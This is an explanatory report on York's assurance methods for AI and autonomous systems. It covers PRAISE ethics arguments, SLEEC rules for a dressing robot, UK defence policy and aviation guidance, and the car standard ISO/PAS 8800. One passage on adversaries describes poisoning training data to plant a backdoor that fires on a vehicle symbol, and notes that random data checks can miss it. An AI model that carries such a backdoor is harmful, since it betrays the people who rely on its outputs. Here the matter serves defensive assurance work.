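The top claim in PRAISE is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" by a social contract in which the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. A rejection must be reasonable to count, because anyone can object to any decision. They take this test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

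The claim directly below, about justice, is the main part of the argument. It states that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable constraints on human autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. An equitable distribution need not be equal, but it has to take account of existing injustices. Three further arguments support the justice claim.

| Principle | Claim | What the team has to show for each group |
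| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | The system benefits the people it is supposed to benefit | The kind, likelihood and importance of each benefit, and that it lasts |
| Non-maleficence | The system causes no unjustified harm | The kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard, and that it stays under control |
| Respect for human autonomy | The system does not unduly constrain people | That it does not manipulate or deceive them, that it responds to reasons they would endorse, and that they can consent to it and stop it |

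These principles, including justice, come from medical ethics. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four because nobody can assess the claims without enough true, relevant and understandable information. Porter and colleagues leave transparency out of the core principles because it can also do harm, for example if someone uses information about a person against them.

For each of the three supporting arguments, the team produces a table of the people affected, then combines the tables to see which groups benefit and which bear the burdens.

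### Groups that bear risk without benefit

Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imagined driverless taxi service from a city's main railway station. They apply three rules, inspired by the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on the ethics of risk:

- No group may bear risk and receive no benefit.
- A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation.
- No group that bears risk may have its autonomy unduly constrained.

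| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Result under the first two rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | Acceptable if the benefits are more than minimal |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, being filmed | Compensation needed if the benefits are minimal |
| Human taxi drivers | None identified | Loss of work | Unacceptable without a benefit or compensation, such as retraining |

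Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deployment would be unethical if the team cannot remove an unacceptable combination. This is much stricter than adding up costs and benefits. Suppose 100,000 passengers each gain £50 a year and 200 drivers each lose £20,000. The total gain is £5 million and the total loss is £4 million, so the service passes a simple cost-benefit test. Under PRAISE, it would be unacceptable until somebody compensated the drivers.

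The result depends on how the team divides people into groups. When Porter and colleagues list the groups at risk, they put taxi drivers in the same category as pedestrians and residents. A team that kept this category could count cleaner air as a benefit to the drivers, and the first rule would no longer protect them. Porter and colleagues avoid this by considering the drivers separately when they apply the rules, but the pattern doesn't require other teams to do so. The pattern also sets no threshold for a "minimal" benefit.

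The team must also check that the service doesn't entrench inequalities. For example, disabled people may be unable to use the taxis, or poorer residents may have to travel further to find affordable transport.

### A trial on a telephone assistant

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes the first use of PRAISE on a real system. The system, Dora, is an automated assistant that telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, such as a check after cataract surgery. At the time, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned it. Researchers from York and staff from Ufonia, which develops Dora, worked through the pattern in four workshops.

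Dora's results illustrate what a justice argument has to cover. Measured against an eye specialist who did not know its decisions, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%. Suppose it calls 1,000 patients, of whom the specialist would want to see 100. Dora would miss about six of those 100 and refer 126 others unnecessarily, while 774 would rightly avoid an appointment.

A table of groups would list "patients" once, with both benefits and risks, and they would pass the first rule. That could be fair if every patient had the same small chance of being missed, but it would be harder to defend if the six were mostly people with poor hearing or limited English. Another review covered 1,015 calls, of which patients completed 742. The 273 incomplete calls matter too, because a service that works only for people who complete the call may widen existing inequalities.

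The workshops produced some unexpected insights, especially about risks to the autonomy of frontline clinicians. Porter and colleagues had said that PRAISE would show its value partly by revealing issues that other methods miss and partly by leading to concrete changes. The finding about clinicians is some evidence that it reveals such issues, although nobody tried another method for comparison. As for concrete changes, Kaas and colleagues claim only that PRAISE helps people start to develop solutions.

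These results were interim, and workshops with a wider range of stakeholders were still being planned. This is a serious limitation because the method's central question is what the people affected could reasonably reject.

### Building the argument from the bottom up

Burr and Leslie had already proposed a different method at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, in *Ethical Assurance* (2021). They thought the goals of research on assuring machine learning were too narrow. For instance, AMLAS includes interpretability only if it affects safety, but a patient may deserve an explanation even of a safe decision.

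Their method repeats three steps: reflect, act and justify. They illustrate it with a hypothetical hospital tool that estimates how likely patients are to deteriorate. The team first reflects on its goal, such as advancing health equity, and defines what that means in this hospital. It may realise that people with poor access to healthcare are missing from the data. It then acts, perhaps by asking clinicians and social care workers to examine the data for bias. Finally, it justifies its claims with evidence from this work.

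Burr and Leslie also require a "warrant", the reason the evidence supports the claim. For example, test results might show that the tool satisfies a particular fairness formula. Someone still has to explain why this is the right formula, and the warrant could be that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after deliberation.

PRAISE gives teams a detailed template from the start. Burr and Leslie would prefer patterns to emerge from completed cases that share a structure, or from discussions among the people affected. They also use a simpler notation than GSN so that more people can take part. Porter and colleagues describe PRAISE as a hybrid, because York supplies the template but wants the people affected to help complete it and, if necessary, change it.

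The bottom-up method can follow local concerns more closely, but it also lets a team choose which goals to argue for. The hospital could present a good argument about fairness to patients and never mention the nurses whose work the tool changes. PRAISE makes such an omission harder because the team has to consider benefits, harms and autonomy for every affected group.

### The joint platform

The two institutions combined their work in the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, a free, open-source tool for building assurance cases about ethical goals. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* announced the platform in June 2024. The third partner was a government unit for responsible technology. Representatives of the Care Quality Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office, NHS England and other bodies had contributed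 in workshops over several months, which also led to a report for policymakers. York's programme funded the project from April to December 2023, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance Platform*.

York mentioned that the government had used the platform as a case study. That case study, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* on the government's website, comes from the platform's developers, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, so it is not an independent evaluation.

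The next project applied the method to digital twins, computer models that mirror a real object or system using data from it. The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* lists the Turing as the leader and York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy as a partner. Burr reported in the announcement of an August 2025 talk, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of AI*, that two publicly funded research projects were using the method, in healthcare and aviation. A harder test of the method would be for a regulator to approve or reject a product based on such an argument.

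### Rules for a robot that helps people dress

Engineers can make little use of an ethical argument until they can turn it into requirements. Habli and colleagues describe a possible way to do this for a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot also monitors and talks to the user, controls the heating, lights and curtains, and can contact a support team.

These functions make the robot safer but also more intrusive. Suppose the user falls while half dressed. Switching on a camera for the support team could bring help sooner, but it would compromise the user's privacy and dignity by letting strangers see them in that state. Whether it respects the user's autonomy may depend on what they have agreed to.

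York's researchers call the relevant norms SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. To derive rules, a team considers each of the robot's capabilities in light of principles such as privacy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this process can add capabilities as well as restrict them. For example, if a care robot can recognise that a patient is unwell, the duty of care means it also needs a way to call for help.

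Each rule takes the form "when this happens, do that", followed by any exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a rule for when a user asks a healthcare robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why. A further exception applies if the user is highly distressed.

| Is the user undressed? | Is the user highly distressed? | What the robot does |
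| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | No | Keeps them closed and explains why |
| Yes | Yes | Opens the curtains |
| No | Yes | Opens the curtains |

The first exception puts privacy and dignity above the user's request. The second gives priority to relieving distress, which is a form of psychological harm.

Translating "unless" into logic is surprisingly difficult. Earlier versions treated it as "or", so that "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" became "the curtains open or the user is undressed". That statement is true if both halves are true, so it would allow the robot to open the curtains on an undressed user. With two exceptions, there are also two ways to write the formula, and they are not equivalent. Let p mean that the curtains open, q that the user is undressed and r that the user is highly distressed:

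p ∨ q ∨ r  and  (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r)

If the user is undressed and calm, the robot is right to keep the curtains closed, but this behaviour satisfies the first formula of the rule and violates the second. The reformulated rule avoids this conflict by stating what the robot should do in each case.

Once the rules are in precise logic, software can check them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) proposes using SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If someone added a rule that the robot must never open the curtains on an undressed user, a solver could show that it contradicts the third row of the table, but people would have to decide which rule to change. The paper also calls for an ethical review of the whole system, however good the rules are.

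The robot must also recognise when its rules apply. If a user asked it to open the curtains once a day while undressed and calm, and 2% of the time it failed to notice that the user was undressed, it would expose the user about seven times a year. The ethical argument therefore needs the kind of evidence about a learned component that AMLAS covers.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same approach to derive nine ethical rules for an assistive care robot. It leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control logic. This may be sensible engineering, but it separates safety from ethics again, and somebody has to check that the control logic and the ethical rules don't conflict.

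### Justifying a trade-off or recording it

The curtain rule records a decision that distress outweighs privacy, but not the reason for it. In PRAISE, the reasons are supposed to come from reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The participants compare their intuitions about the case with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts. They then propose changes until everyone can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. For the taxi service, they might agree if the council publishes air-quality data and the drivers receive retraining.

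Such a discussion can justify a trade-off if people give good reasons and the design changes in response. But the finished diagram might look much the same if the team had simply written that the stakeholders agreed. There is also no common scale for comparing a shorter journey with a loss of privacy. Porter and colleagues accept that measuring non-financial benefits, non-physical harms and constraints on autonomy is an unsolved problem.

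They reply that the tables can show this uncertainty openly, and that PRAISE is meant to support human judgement, not to be a checklist. Burr and Leslie add that ethical arguments should always remain open to revision, which they consider a strength. These replies are reasonable, but they mean the justification is only as good as the discussion behind it, so a reviewer would need to see the objections people raised and what the team did about them.

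### Who decides what is equitable?

Porter and colleagues want the decision to come from a multidisciplinary team and the affected groups or their trusted representatives, with the most vulnerable well represented. An independent person, such as an ethicist, would keep the discussion focused on what the participants could justify to everyone. They warn that without these safeguards, the process could simply serve the dominant interests.

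They considered Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine that they don't know their own place in society. They thought it more realistic to hold people to a shared aim of finding an acceptable outcome, although they admitted that this too assumes better motives than people sometimes have.

Someone must still choose the representatives and decide whose objections are reasonable. If nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise, a taxi company that dislikes paying for retraining can block an agreement as easily as a driver can. Porter and colleagues would call a purely selfish objection unreasonable, but they don't say who has the authority to overrule it. They also suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent on behalf of people who can't, which might suit pedestrians but leaves them relying on a regulator they didn't choose.

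Who counts as affected is just as contentious. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include miners, the workers who label training images, and future generations. They leave the question open, but warn that a scope chosen for convenience can become "wilful myopia".

### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using ethical language to make a questionable project look respectable. A detailed diagram could help a company do this, much as paper safety made the Nimrod look safe. Burr and Leslie reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticise than a vague statement of values. They also require documented links between actions and justifications throughout a project, and these would be hard to invent at the end.

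Porter and colleagues respond to a related criticism by Luke Munn, who called ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless. They point out that PRAISE defines its terms and provides for handling conflicts between principles. They also expect companies to find ethics harder to ignore as regulators make more use of ethical frameworks. This last reply depends on regulators, since PRAISE has no power of enforcement.

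Burr and Leslie's defence works only if outsiders can see the argument. They accept that some evidence is too sensitive to publish, and suggest independent auditors and different levels of access. A company could still publish the argument's reassuring top-level claims and keep the weak evidence for them private. An auditor could test for this by asking what the company changed because of the argument. Burr and Leslie say the right decision may sometimes be to abandon a project, so a company that has used the method many times and never changed or stopped anything would deserve suspicion.

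## Dstl and UK defence, 2021 to 2026

In their 2025 paper, Paterson and colleagues write that AMLAS has supported guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. For defence they cite only a booklet that Dstl published in 2021, and they don't explain what AMLAS contributed to it. Two later documents have clearer links to York's work. In the first, from 2024, the Ministry of Defence used a list of desirable data properties from the 2019 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. In the second, from 2025, the military aviation regulator named AMLAS as guidance that developers could consider. Neither document mentions SACE.

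### Dstl's biscuit book

Dstl wrote the booklet to help the people it works with think about assurance, according to its introductory web page, *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2021). Dstl calls the booklet a "biscuit book" because readers can dip into it over tea and a biscuit.

Dstl's booklet *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines assurance as a compelling case that a system or algorithm is trustworthy. People value autonomous systems for their ability to respond to events they weren't programmed for, but this ability also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

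The assurance a system needs depends partly on how widely and how long people will use it. Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours on average. If the army uses five of them for 100 hours each, the chance of any dangerous failure is about 5%. If it uses 1,000 of them for 1,000 hours each, it should expect about 100 dangerous failures.

Dstl wants evidence about the development process and the finished product. It also wants negative evidence, which developers get by trying to make the system misbehave. If they find none, they probably haven't looked hard enough. Asking for negative evidence is a practical answer to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because a reviewer can ask to see the failures.

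Much of the advice resembles AMLAS, including the points that training data partly express the requirements, that developers need different data for testing, and that they should run most or all tests on the hardware the system will use. The resemblance doesn't show that Dstl took the advice from AMLAS. The 2019 survey already covered some of the same topics, and Rob Ashmore of Dstl was one of its authors, so ideas may also have passed from Dstl to York.

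### The safety case templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl

Dstl had also commissioned Adelard, the consultancy that led the TIGARS driving project, to write safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) finished the templates in February 2021, the same month the AMLAS guidance came out. They had discussed parts of the templates at two workshops with people from the ministry and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany. Philippa Ryan, one of the Adelard authors, later worked with York's researchers and co-wrote the BIG Argument with them.

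There are five main templates:

- developing the system's safety requirements
- analysing its hazards
- monitoring a learned component while it operates
- arguing that a learned sensor is good enough
- changing the system after it enters service

The templates use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation instead of GSN. A CAE argument can use five kinds of step: dividing a claim into parts, making it more precise, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, calculating or proving a value, and supporting the claim with evidence. Each step should have a side claim that explains why it is valid.

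For example, a team might replace the claim that a camera system detects vehicles reliably enough with the claim that it meets a list of requirements. The side claim would then be that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The stop-sign requirement of a mean average precision of 0.90 would probably fail to meet this side claim, because a detector could achieve that score and still never detect some signs. AMLAS has a similar claim in stage 2, but CAE requires a justification at every step. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit the side claims from their diagrams for brevity, but say that a real safety case would need them.

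For a learned sensor, the template combines evidence from real and simulated trials with evidence about development, including data and training. The monitoring template adds three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. The team then considers how well the sensor performs alone, with the guards, and as part of the whole system. This is closer to the runtime assurance in SACE than to AMLAS.

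The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim (rebutting) or its support (undercutting). Hawkins made the same distinction when he wrote about York's methods in 2025. Possible defeaters include a missed hazard, personal bias and too few tests. As the team answers each one, it adds new claims and evidence to the safety case.

A team could in principle calculate the effect of a defeater. Let c₁ be its confidence in a claim before considering the defeater, and d the chance that the defeater is justified. If the evidence would then be worthless, the remaining confidence is:

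c₂ = c₁ × (1 − d)

If c₁ is 95% and there is a 10% chance that the tests were unrepresentative, c₂ is 85.5%. This formula is only an illustration. Bloomfield and colleagues regard such calculations as a research topic and expect many teams to use judgement instead, which seems wise given how little evidence supports the calculations.

| | AMLAS | Adelard's templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | One learned component | The system's requirements and hazards, a learned sensor, its monitor and later changes |
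| Notation | GSN | CAE |
| How a team uses it | Completes an argument pattern at the end of each stage | Adapts a starting structure and explains its reasoning |
| How it handles doubt | Confidence arguments | Side claims and defeaters |
| Link to development | 17 activities in six stages | Suggestions for evidence, without an equivalent set of activities |

Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes for a template. One is like a form for a legal will, where the user only fills in the details. The other does the routine work and leaves the user to do the thinking. They want something closer to the second, because the technology is too new for a form. AMLAS is closer to a form, although its users still have to make difficult judgements.

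Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates for not linking the argument to the activities of machine-learning development. AMLAS does link them, which is an advantage for a team that doesn't know what to do next. Their other criticism, that the templates don't go into the details of learned components, is too harsh, because Adelard's report discusses data, training and measures of performance for object detectors.

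### What the ministry requires of an AI project

The Ministry of Defence's main AI policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose public part is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that plan missions, and language models used in personnel work. It excludes ordinary office tools whose output poses little risk. The policy uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

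Among other things, a project must:

- assess the ethical risks at the outset and again after any important change
- identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action
- analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the data, and report new ones to the people responsible for the whole system's safety
- define the operating context and show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside it
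- keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification
- record where the data came from
- monitor the AI's performance and surroundings during use

Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have suitable assurance. The organisation's executive board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. Approval for a project depends on its ethical risk.

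| Ethical risk after precautions | Who approves the project |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee for investment approvals |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

Basing approval on the risk that remains after precautions creates a weakness. If a surveillance project has a severe risk of mistaking civilians for soldiers, but the team decides that a human check reduces the risk to moderate, the project no longer needs approval from outside its own organisation. The lower rating needs evidence that people will catch the mistakes, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will. The Ministry of Defence recommends independent ethical assurance where the ethical risk is significant,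 but doesn't require it.

Ethical approval doesn't replace safety approval. Where appropriate, the project must also comply with Defence Standard 00-56. The ministry forbids the use of AI in any application where the problems of assuring it present too much risk.

The public part of JSP 936 names neither AMLAS nor SACE. Its connection with York is a list of data properties that the ministry credits to Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson: data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. AMLAS uses the same four properties. The ministry only recommends them, but it requires separate verification data. AMLAS also requires separate verification data, as do many other approaches, and the ministry doesn't credit York for the idea.

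AMLAS could still help a project meet a more difficult requirement. The ministry accepts that, with machine learning, the finished program often can't be traced back to a high-level software requirement. A project must therefore show that its training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Stages 2 to 4 of AMLAS produce an argument about much the same thing.

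The ministry described JSP 936 as an "aiming point" and didn't expect every organisation to comply immediately. Its second part, which contains guidance, isn't public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for defence AI developers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows the AI life cycle and indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence.

### AMLAS as guidance for military aircraft

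The Military Aviation Authority (2024) told those it regulates that the technology had grown so fast that the necessary standards did not exist. In October 2025, its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) listed AMLAS as one of four sources of guidance that applicants can consider. The others come from the European aviation regulator, a joint standards group and the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

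Applicants who want to use AI in a certified military aircraft should agree with the regulator how they will assure the AI. They can use AMLAS to prepare their proposal, but this is optional and doesn't guarantee approval. The regulator considers the same guidance relevant to uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control equipment.

The Military Aviation Authority's technical advice suits AMLAS well. For early applications, it recommends methods such as supervised learning with large, high-quality data sets, and models that stay fixed during use. Systems that keep adapting in flight would be much harder to certify. The Authority also recommends conventional safety monitors, so that less depends on the learned component. It warns that nobody can test AI in all foreseeable conditions, so applicants have to allow for unexpected behaviour even after testing.

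This is the clearest sign that UK defence takes AMLAS seriously, but it does not show that an aircraft has passed certification with an AMLAS safety case.

### Warships and the Thales evaluation

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), naval engineers at a safety engineering company, argue in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that AMLAS isn't yet suited to functions that need the highest levels of assurance. They prefer to adapt IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. That standard has four safety integrity levels, and developers need more evidence at each higher level.

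For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one in 100 million. By the sampling formula, a team relying only on tests would need about 300,000 hours without a failure for the lowest level and 300 million for the highest, which is impossible for a new ship. Under AMLAS, more critical models need more independent verification, but it has no comparable scale for deciding how much evidence is enough. Barker and colleagues' criticism is fair on this point, but they are less accurate when they include large language models among the main concerns of AMLAS, since York designed it for more traditional models.

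Thales UK has examined how AMLAS might work with naval electro-optic sensors, which include ordinary and infrared cameras. Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at the company, presented the work at a naval technology conference in April 2026. The conference summary, Murali (2026), in *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, lists these features:

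- an assurance process aligned with AMLAS
- stricter assurance as the system becomes more autonomous
- health monitoring, watchdogs (which detect software that has stopped responding) and the ability to keep working after a fault
- Systems Theoretic Process Analysis for hazards caused by malfunctions, and SOTIF for those caused by using the system in unsuitable conditions

AMLAS has no scale for how much evidence a system needs, and requiring stricter assurance for more autonomous systems could supply part of one. A camera system that flags possible threats for a sailor to check would need less evidence than one that acts while the sailor only supervises. The level of autonomy isn't a complete guide, though, because a busy sailor may approve the system's suggestions without checking them.

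The summary gives no error rates, test sizes, examples of hazards that engineers found using AMLAS, or other results. It therefore shows that a large defence company considered the method worth examining, but not that the method improved the sensors. A useful result would be a list of faults that Thales found with AMLAS but had missed with its existing process.

### Adversaries who change the inputs

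The ministry requires its projects to consider several problems that are milder or less common in civilian life. It doesn't relate them to York's methods, but each makes particular steps of AMLAS or SACE harder to carry out.

The first is that an enemy may try to make the system fail. This mainly affects stage 5 of AMLAS, in which testers check the finished model. If a detector finds military vehicles in 3,000 independent images without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 in similar conditions. But an enemy who discovers a pattern that defeats the detector can paint it on every vehicle. The detector might then miss all of them, and the earlier figure would no longer apply.

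SACE has the same difficulty in stage 2, where engineers assess hazardous scenarios. They might give little attention to a very unlikely combination of events, but an enemy can create that combination deliberately and repeat it. A health monitor might detect that a laser has dazzled a camera, but it would be much less likely to detect a convincing decoy, because the camera would be working normally.

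An enemy can also interfere before the system enters service. Dstl warns that someone who changes a small amount of training data can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only in very specific circumstances. For example, the model might work well except when a vehicle carries a certain symbol. Independent verification data wouldn't reveal this unless some of the images contained the symbol.

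Stage 3 of AMLAS includes checks on the data, but a random check could easily miss the altered images. If an enemy changed 50 images out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 61% of the time. Even a reviewer who saw one might not notice anything wrong with it. The ministry's requirement to record where all the data came from is important because it lets a team exclude a suspicious source without finding every altered image.

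### Scarce and classified data

Military developers may have very few examples of what they most need to detect. A new enemy vehicle might appear in only 40 independent photographs. If the team keeps 20 for verification and the detector finds the vehicle in all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the detector's miss rate is still about 14%. Using all 40 for verification would lower the limit to about 7%, but would leave none for training.

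This mainly makes stage 3 of AMLAS harder, in which the team must argue that its data are sufficient. The ministry recommends that projects plan for sparse or missing data and check synthetic images from the AI's point of view. A simulated vehicle may look realistic to a person but contain a small regularity that the model learns to depend on. A team with few real photographs would struggle to detect this.

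A model trained on secret images must be classified at least as highly as the images, and combining many images may raise the classification further. Independent testers and reviewers then need security clearance. The SMIRK safety case was useful partly because outsiders could download it and find its faults. Far fewer people can read a classified safety case, and many of them may work for the same ministry or its suppliers.

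### Missions that change

A safety case applies to a particular operating context, but armed forces may have to use equipment somewhere its makers never considered. Suppose a team assures a ship's small-boat detector for use in the English Channel, and the navy then sends the ship to the Gulf. The boats look different there, and hot air distorts the images. Even if the original safety case is excellent, its main claim doesn't cover using the detector in the Gulf.

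The difficulty begins in stage 1 of SACE, where engineers define the operating context. They would have to reconsider the hazards, requirements and data that depend on that context, then repeat some of the tests. When the ministry buys a civilian robot, its staff must identify the "military delta" (the differences between civilian and military use) and test the AI in the new conditions.

There may not be time to do all this before a mission. The ministry allows for considerable uncertainty in a fast-changing operation, provided the people who own the risk understand it and tell everyone involved. A commander could reasonably accept the risk to protect a ship under attack. The safety case should then record that the evidence is missing. Otherwise, people may later treat a successful emergency deployment as evidence that the system was safe.

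Stage 7 of SACE, on operation outside the intended context, is also harder to apply. An office robot can usually stop when it doesn't recognise its surroundings. If a ship's missile warning system stopped for the same reason, the crew might lose its protection when they most needed it. The ministry asks projects to consider whether such a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means continuing to work after a failure. People may die in either case, so the team has to compare the two options for each mission.

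### Harm that is intended

JSP 936 distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects. Engineers need to make the same distinction before they can complete stage 2 of SACE, because if a hazard is any potential source of harm, a weapon that works as intended counts as a hazard.

For example, the engineers might describe a hazardous scenario in which a weapon searching for tanks selects a nearby ambulance as its target. Destroying a tank wouldn't be hazardous in the same sense, although the explosion could still endanger civilians. The engineers also have to consider missed targets, because an overlooked enemy tank may kill friendly soldiers. When they choose between candidate models in stage 4 of AMLAS, a model that misses fewer tanks may wrongly select more civilian vehicles. The two errors harm different people, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which is worse.

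Labels also become harder to define. AMLAS requires accurate labels in stage 3. People can usually agree on whether a picture contains a stop sign, but they can't always tell from a picture whether someone is a lawful target. A soldier who is trying to surrender may look almost the same as one who is still fighting, but the law protects only the first. Careful labelling can't supply information that isn't in the image, so the whole system may need another source of information or a person to make the decision.

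York's ethics pattern, PRAISE, would be even harder to apply to a weapon. Its example rules forbid exposing a group to risk without any benefit to that group, and a weapon does this to the people it is aimed at. The ministry instead asks projects to show that the benefits of using AI clearly outweigh any wider negative effects. This protects the people who bear those effects less well, because a large enough military benefit could justify almost any harm that the law permits.

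## Influence on automotive, medical and AI standards, 2020 to 2026

The Ministry of Defence credits its data properties to the 2019 survey by York and Dstl researchers, and the military aviation regulator lists AMLAS. Links between York and civilian standards are harder to establish, partly because "influence" can mean four things: a standard cites York's work, York staff helped to write it, its content merely resembles York's methods, or a regulator or another public body recommends those methods.

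Citations and recommendations of York's methods are easy to check. A committee member can influence a standard's text, but so can the many other members. Resemblance is the weakest evidence of York's influence, because safety engineers share many ideas. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) covers the accuracy, completeness and representativeness of data. This wording resembles that of AMLAS, but many people who have trained a model would choose similar words.

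### Car standards and ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard that the SMIRK team combined with AMLAS, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun dazzling a working camera. Engineers look for design weaknesses, known in the standard as functional insufficiencies, and for the conditions that trigger them.

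York's AMLAS method depends on ISO 21448 more than the reverse. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or ISO 21448.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) extended both car standards to AI in December 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and deals mainly with machine learning. It includes AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a program that tunes an engine, because ISO 21448 concerns functions that need to understand the vehicle's surroundings.

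In a draft from August 2024, ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed rules about processes or products. Each project therefore has to make its own assurance argument, as it does under AMLAS. The draft also leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. If that analysis misses a hazard, a team following the draft can miss it too, as can a team following AMLAS.

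The most distinctive resemblance is in an annex's argument pattern for supervised learning. The pattern uses assurance claim points, the markers that SACE uses to attach confidence arguments. This is better evidence of a link than a shared word like "accuracy", but the drafters could have found the idea in the public rules for GSN, which have also covered confidence arguments since 2021.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers what happens after a vehicle goes on sale in more detail than AMLAS does. It has sections on collecting data from vehicles in use, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving a model. It also has a section on whether developers can trust the software tools they used to build the model.

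Its testing requirements are based more on those for ordinary software. Every test of an AI component needs pass and fail criteria, and the methods for choosing tests include sorting inputs into groups, which works less well for a learned model than for written code.

### York's part in writing it

According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Simon Burton convenes the ISO working group on AI in road vehicles and led the development of ISO/PAS 8800. This is strong evidence that someone now at York helped write the standard, but weaker evidence that York's methods shaped it. Burton has a doctorate from York, but he then spent decades in industry and was scientific director for safety assurance at a Fraunhofer research institute before taking up his present post. He probably brought ideas from all of these places to the standard.

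Paterson and colleagues claim that AMLAS has supported guidance for the car industry, but they cite only ISO's catalogue page for ISO/PAS 8800, where the description of the standard doesn't mention AMLAS. They claim no part in the standard when they discuss it in their review of related work. AMLAS could still have influenced the standard, since Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS nearly four years earlier.

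York has a clearer influence on how British companies may apply ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025) wrote a worked example for BSI, the UK's national standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He also sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee behind the standard. His example is the stop-sign detector that York uses to explain AMLAS, with the same performance target and four data properties. He never names AMLAS, so a company could follow much of the method without knowing it came from York.

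The example also repeats the weak performance target, a mean average precision of 0.90, which a detector can reach while never detecting some signs. The requirement on false detections has become worse. Paterson and colleagues limit them to fewer than 1% of frames, whereas Hawkins writes that where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that the detector should report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, his wording allows the detector to report a non-existent sign in up to 99% of them.

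### One data requirement in both documents

The completeness requirement for the stop-sign detector shows how closely the two documents match. Under AMLAS, the team checked whether its data covered the six conditions in the robustness requirement, such as rain and fog, and found too few images of heavy rain.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no single matching rule. As Hawkins restates it, the standard requires a team to analyse what could be wrong with its data and what harm that could do. For the shortage of heavy rain, the steps would be roughly these:

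1. Identify the insufficiency, which is that the data include too few images of heavy rain.
2. Find its root cause. Perhaps the people collecting images stayed indoors during storms.
3. Work out which safety requirement it could violate. Here, the detector might fall below its performance target in heavy rain.
4. Write a data requirement with a countermeasure, such as collecting more images in storms or creating synthetic ones.
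5. Record the link between the data requirement and the safety requirement.

Hawkins covers the first step and the last two. He finds the shortage, adds synthetic images and traces the data requirement back to the robustness requirement. He uses generative AI for the rain and glare and simple mathematical models for the fog, and people check a random sample of the AI-generated images. He doesn't look for a root cause or analyse how the shortage could make the detector unsafe. He says the example doesn't address every requirement in the standard, but the two steps he omits are where ISO/PAS 8800 differs most from AMLAS.

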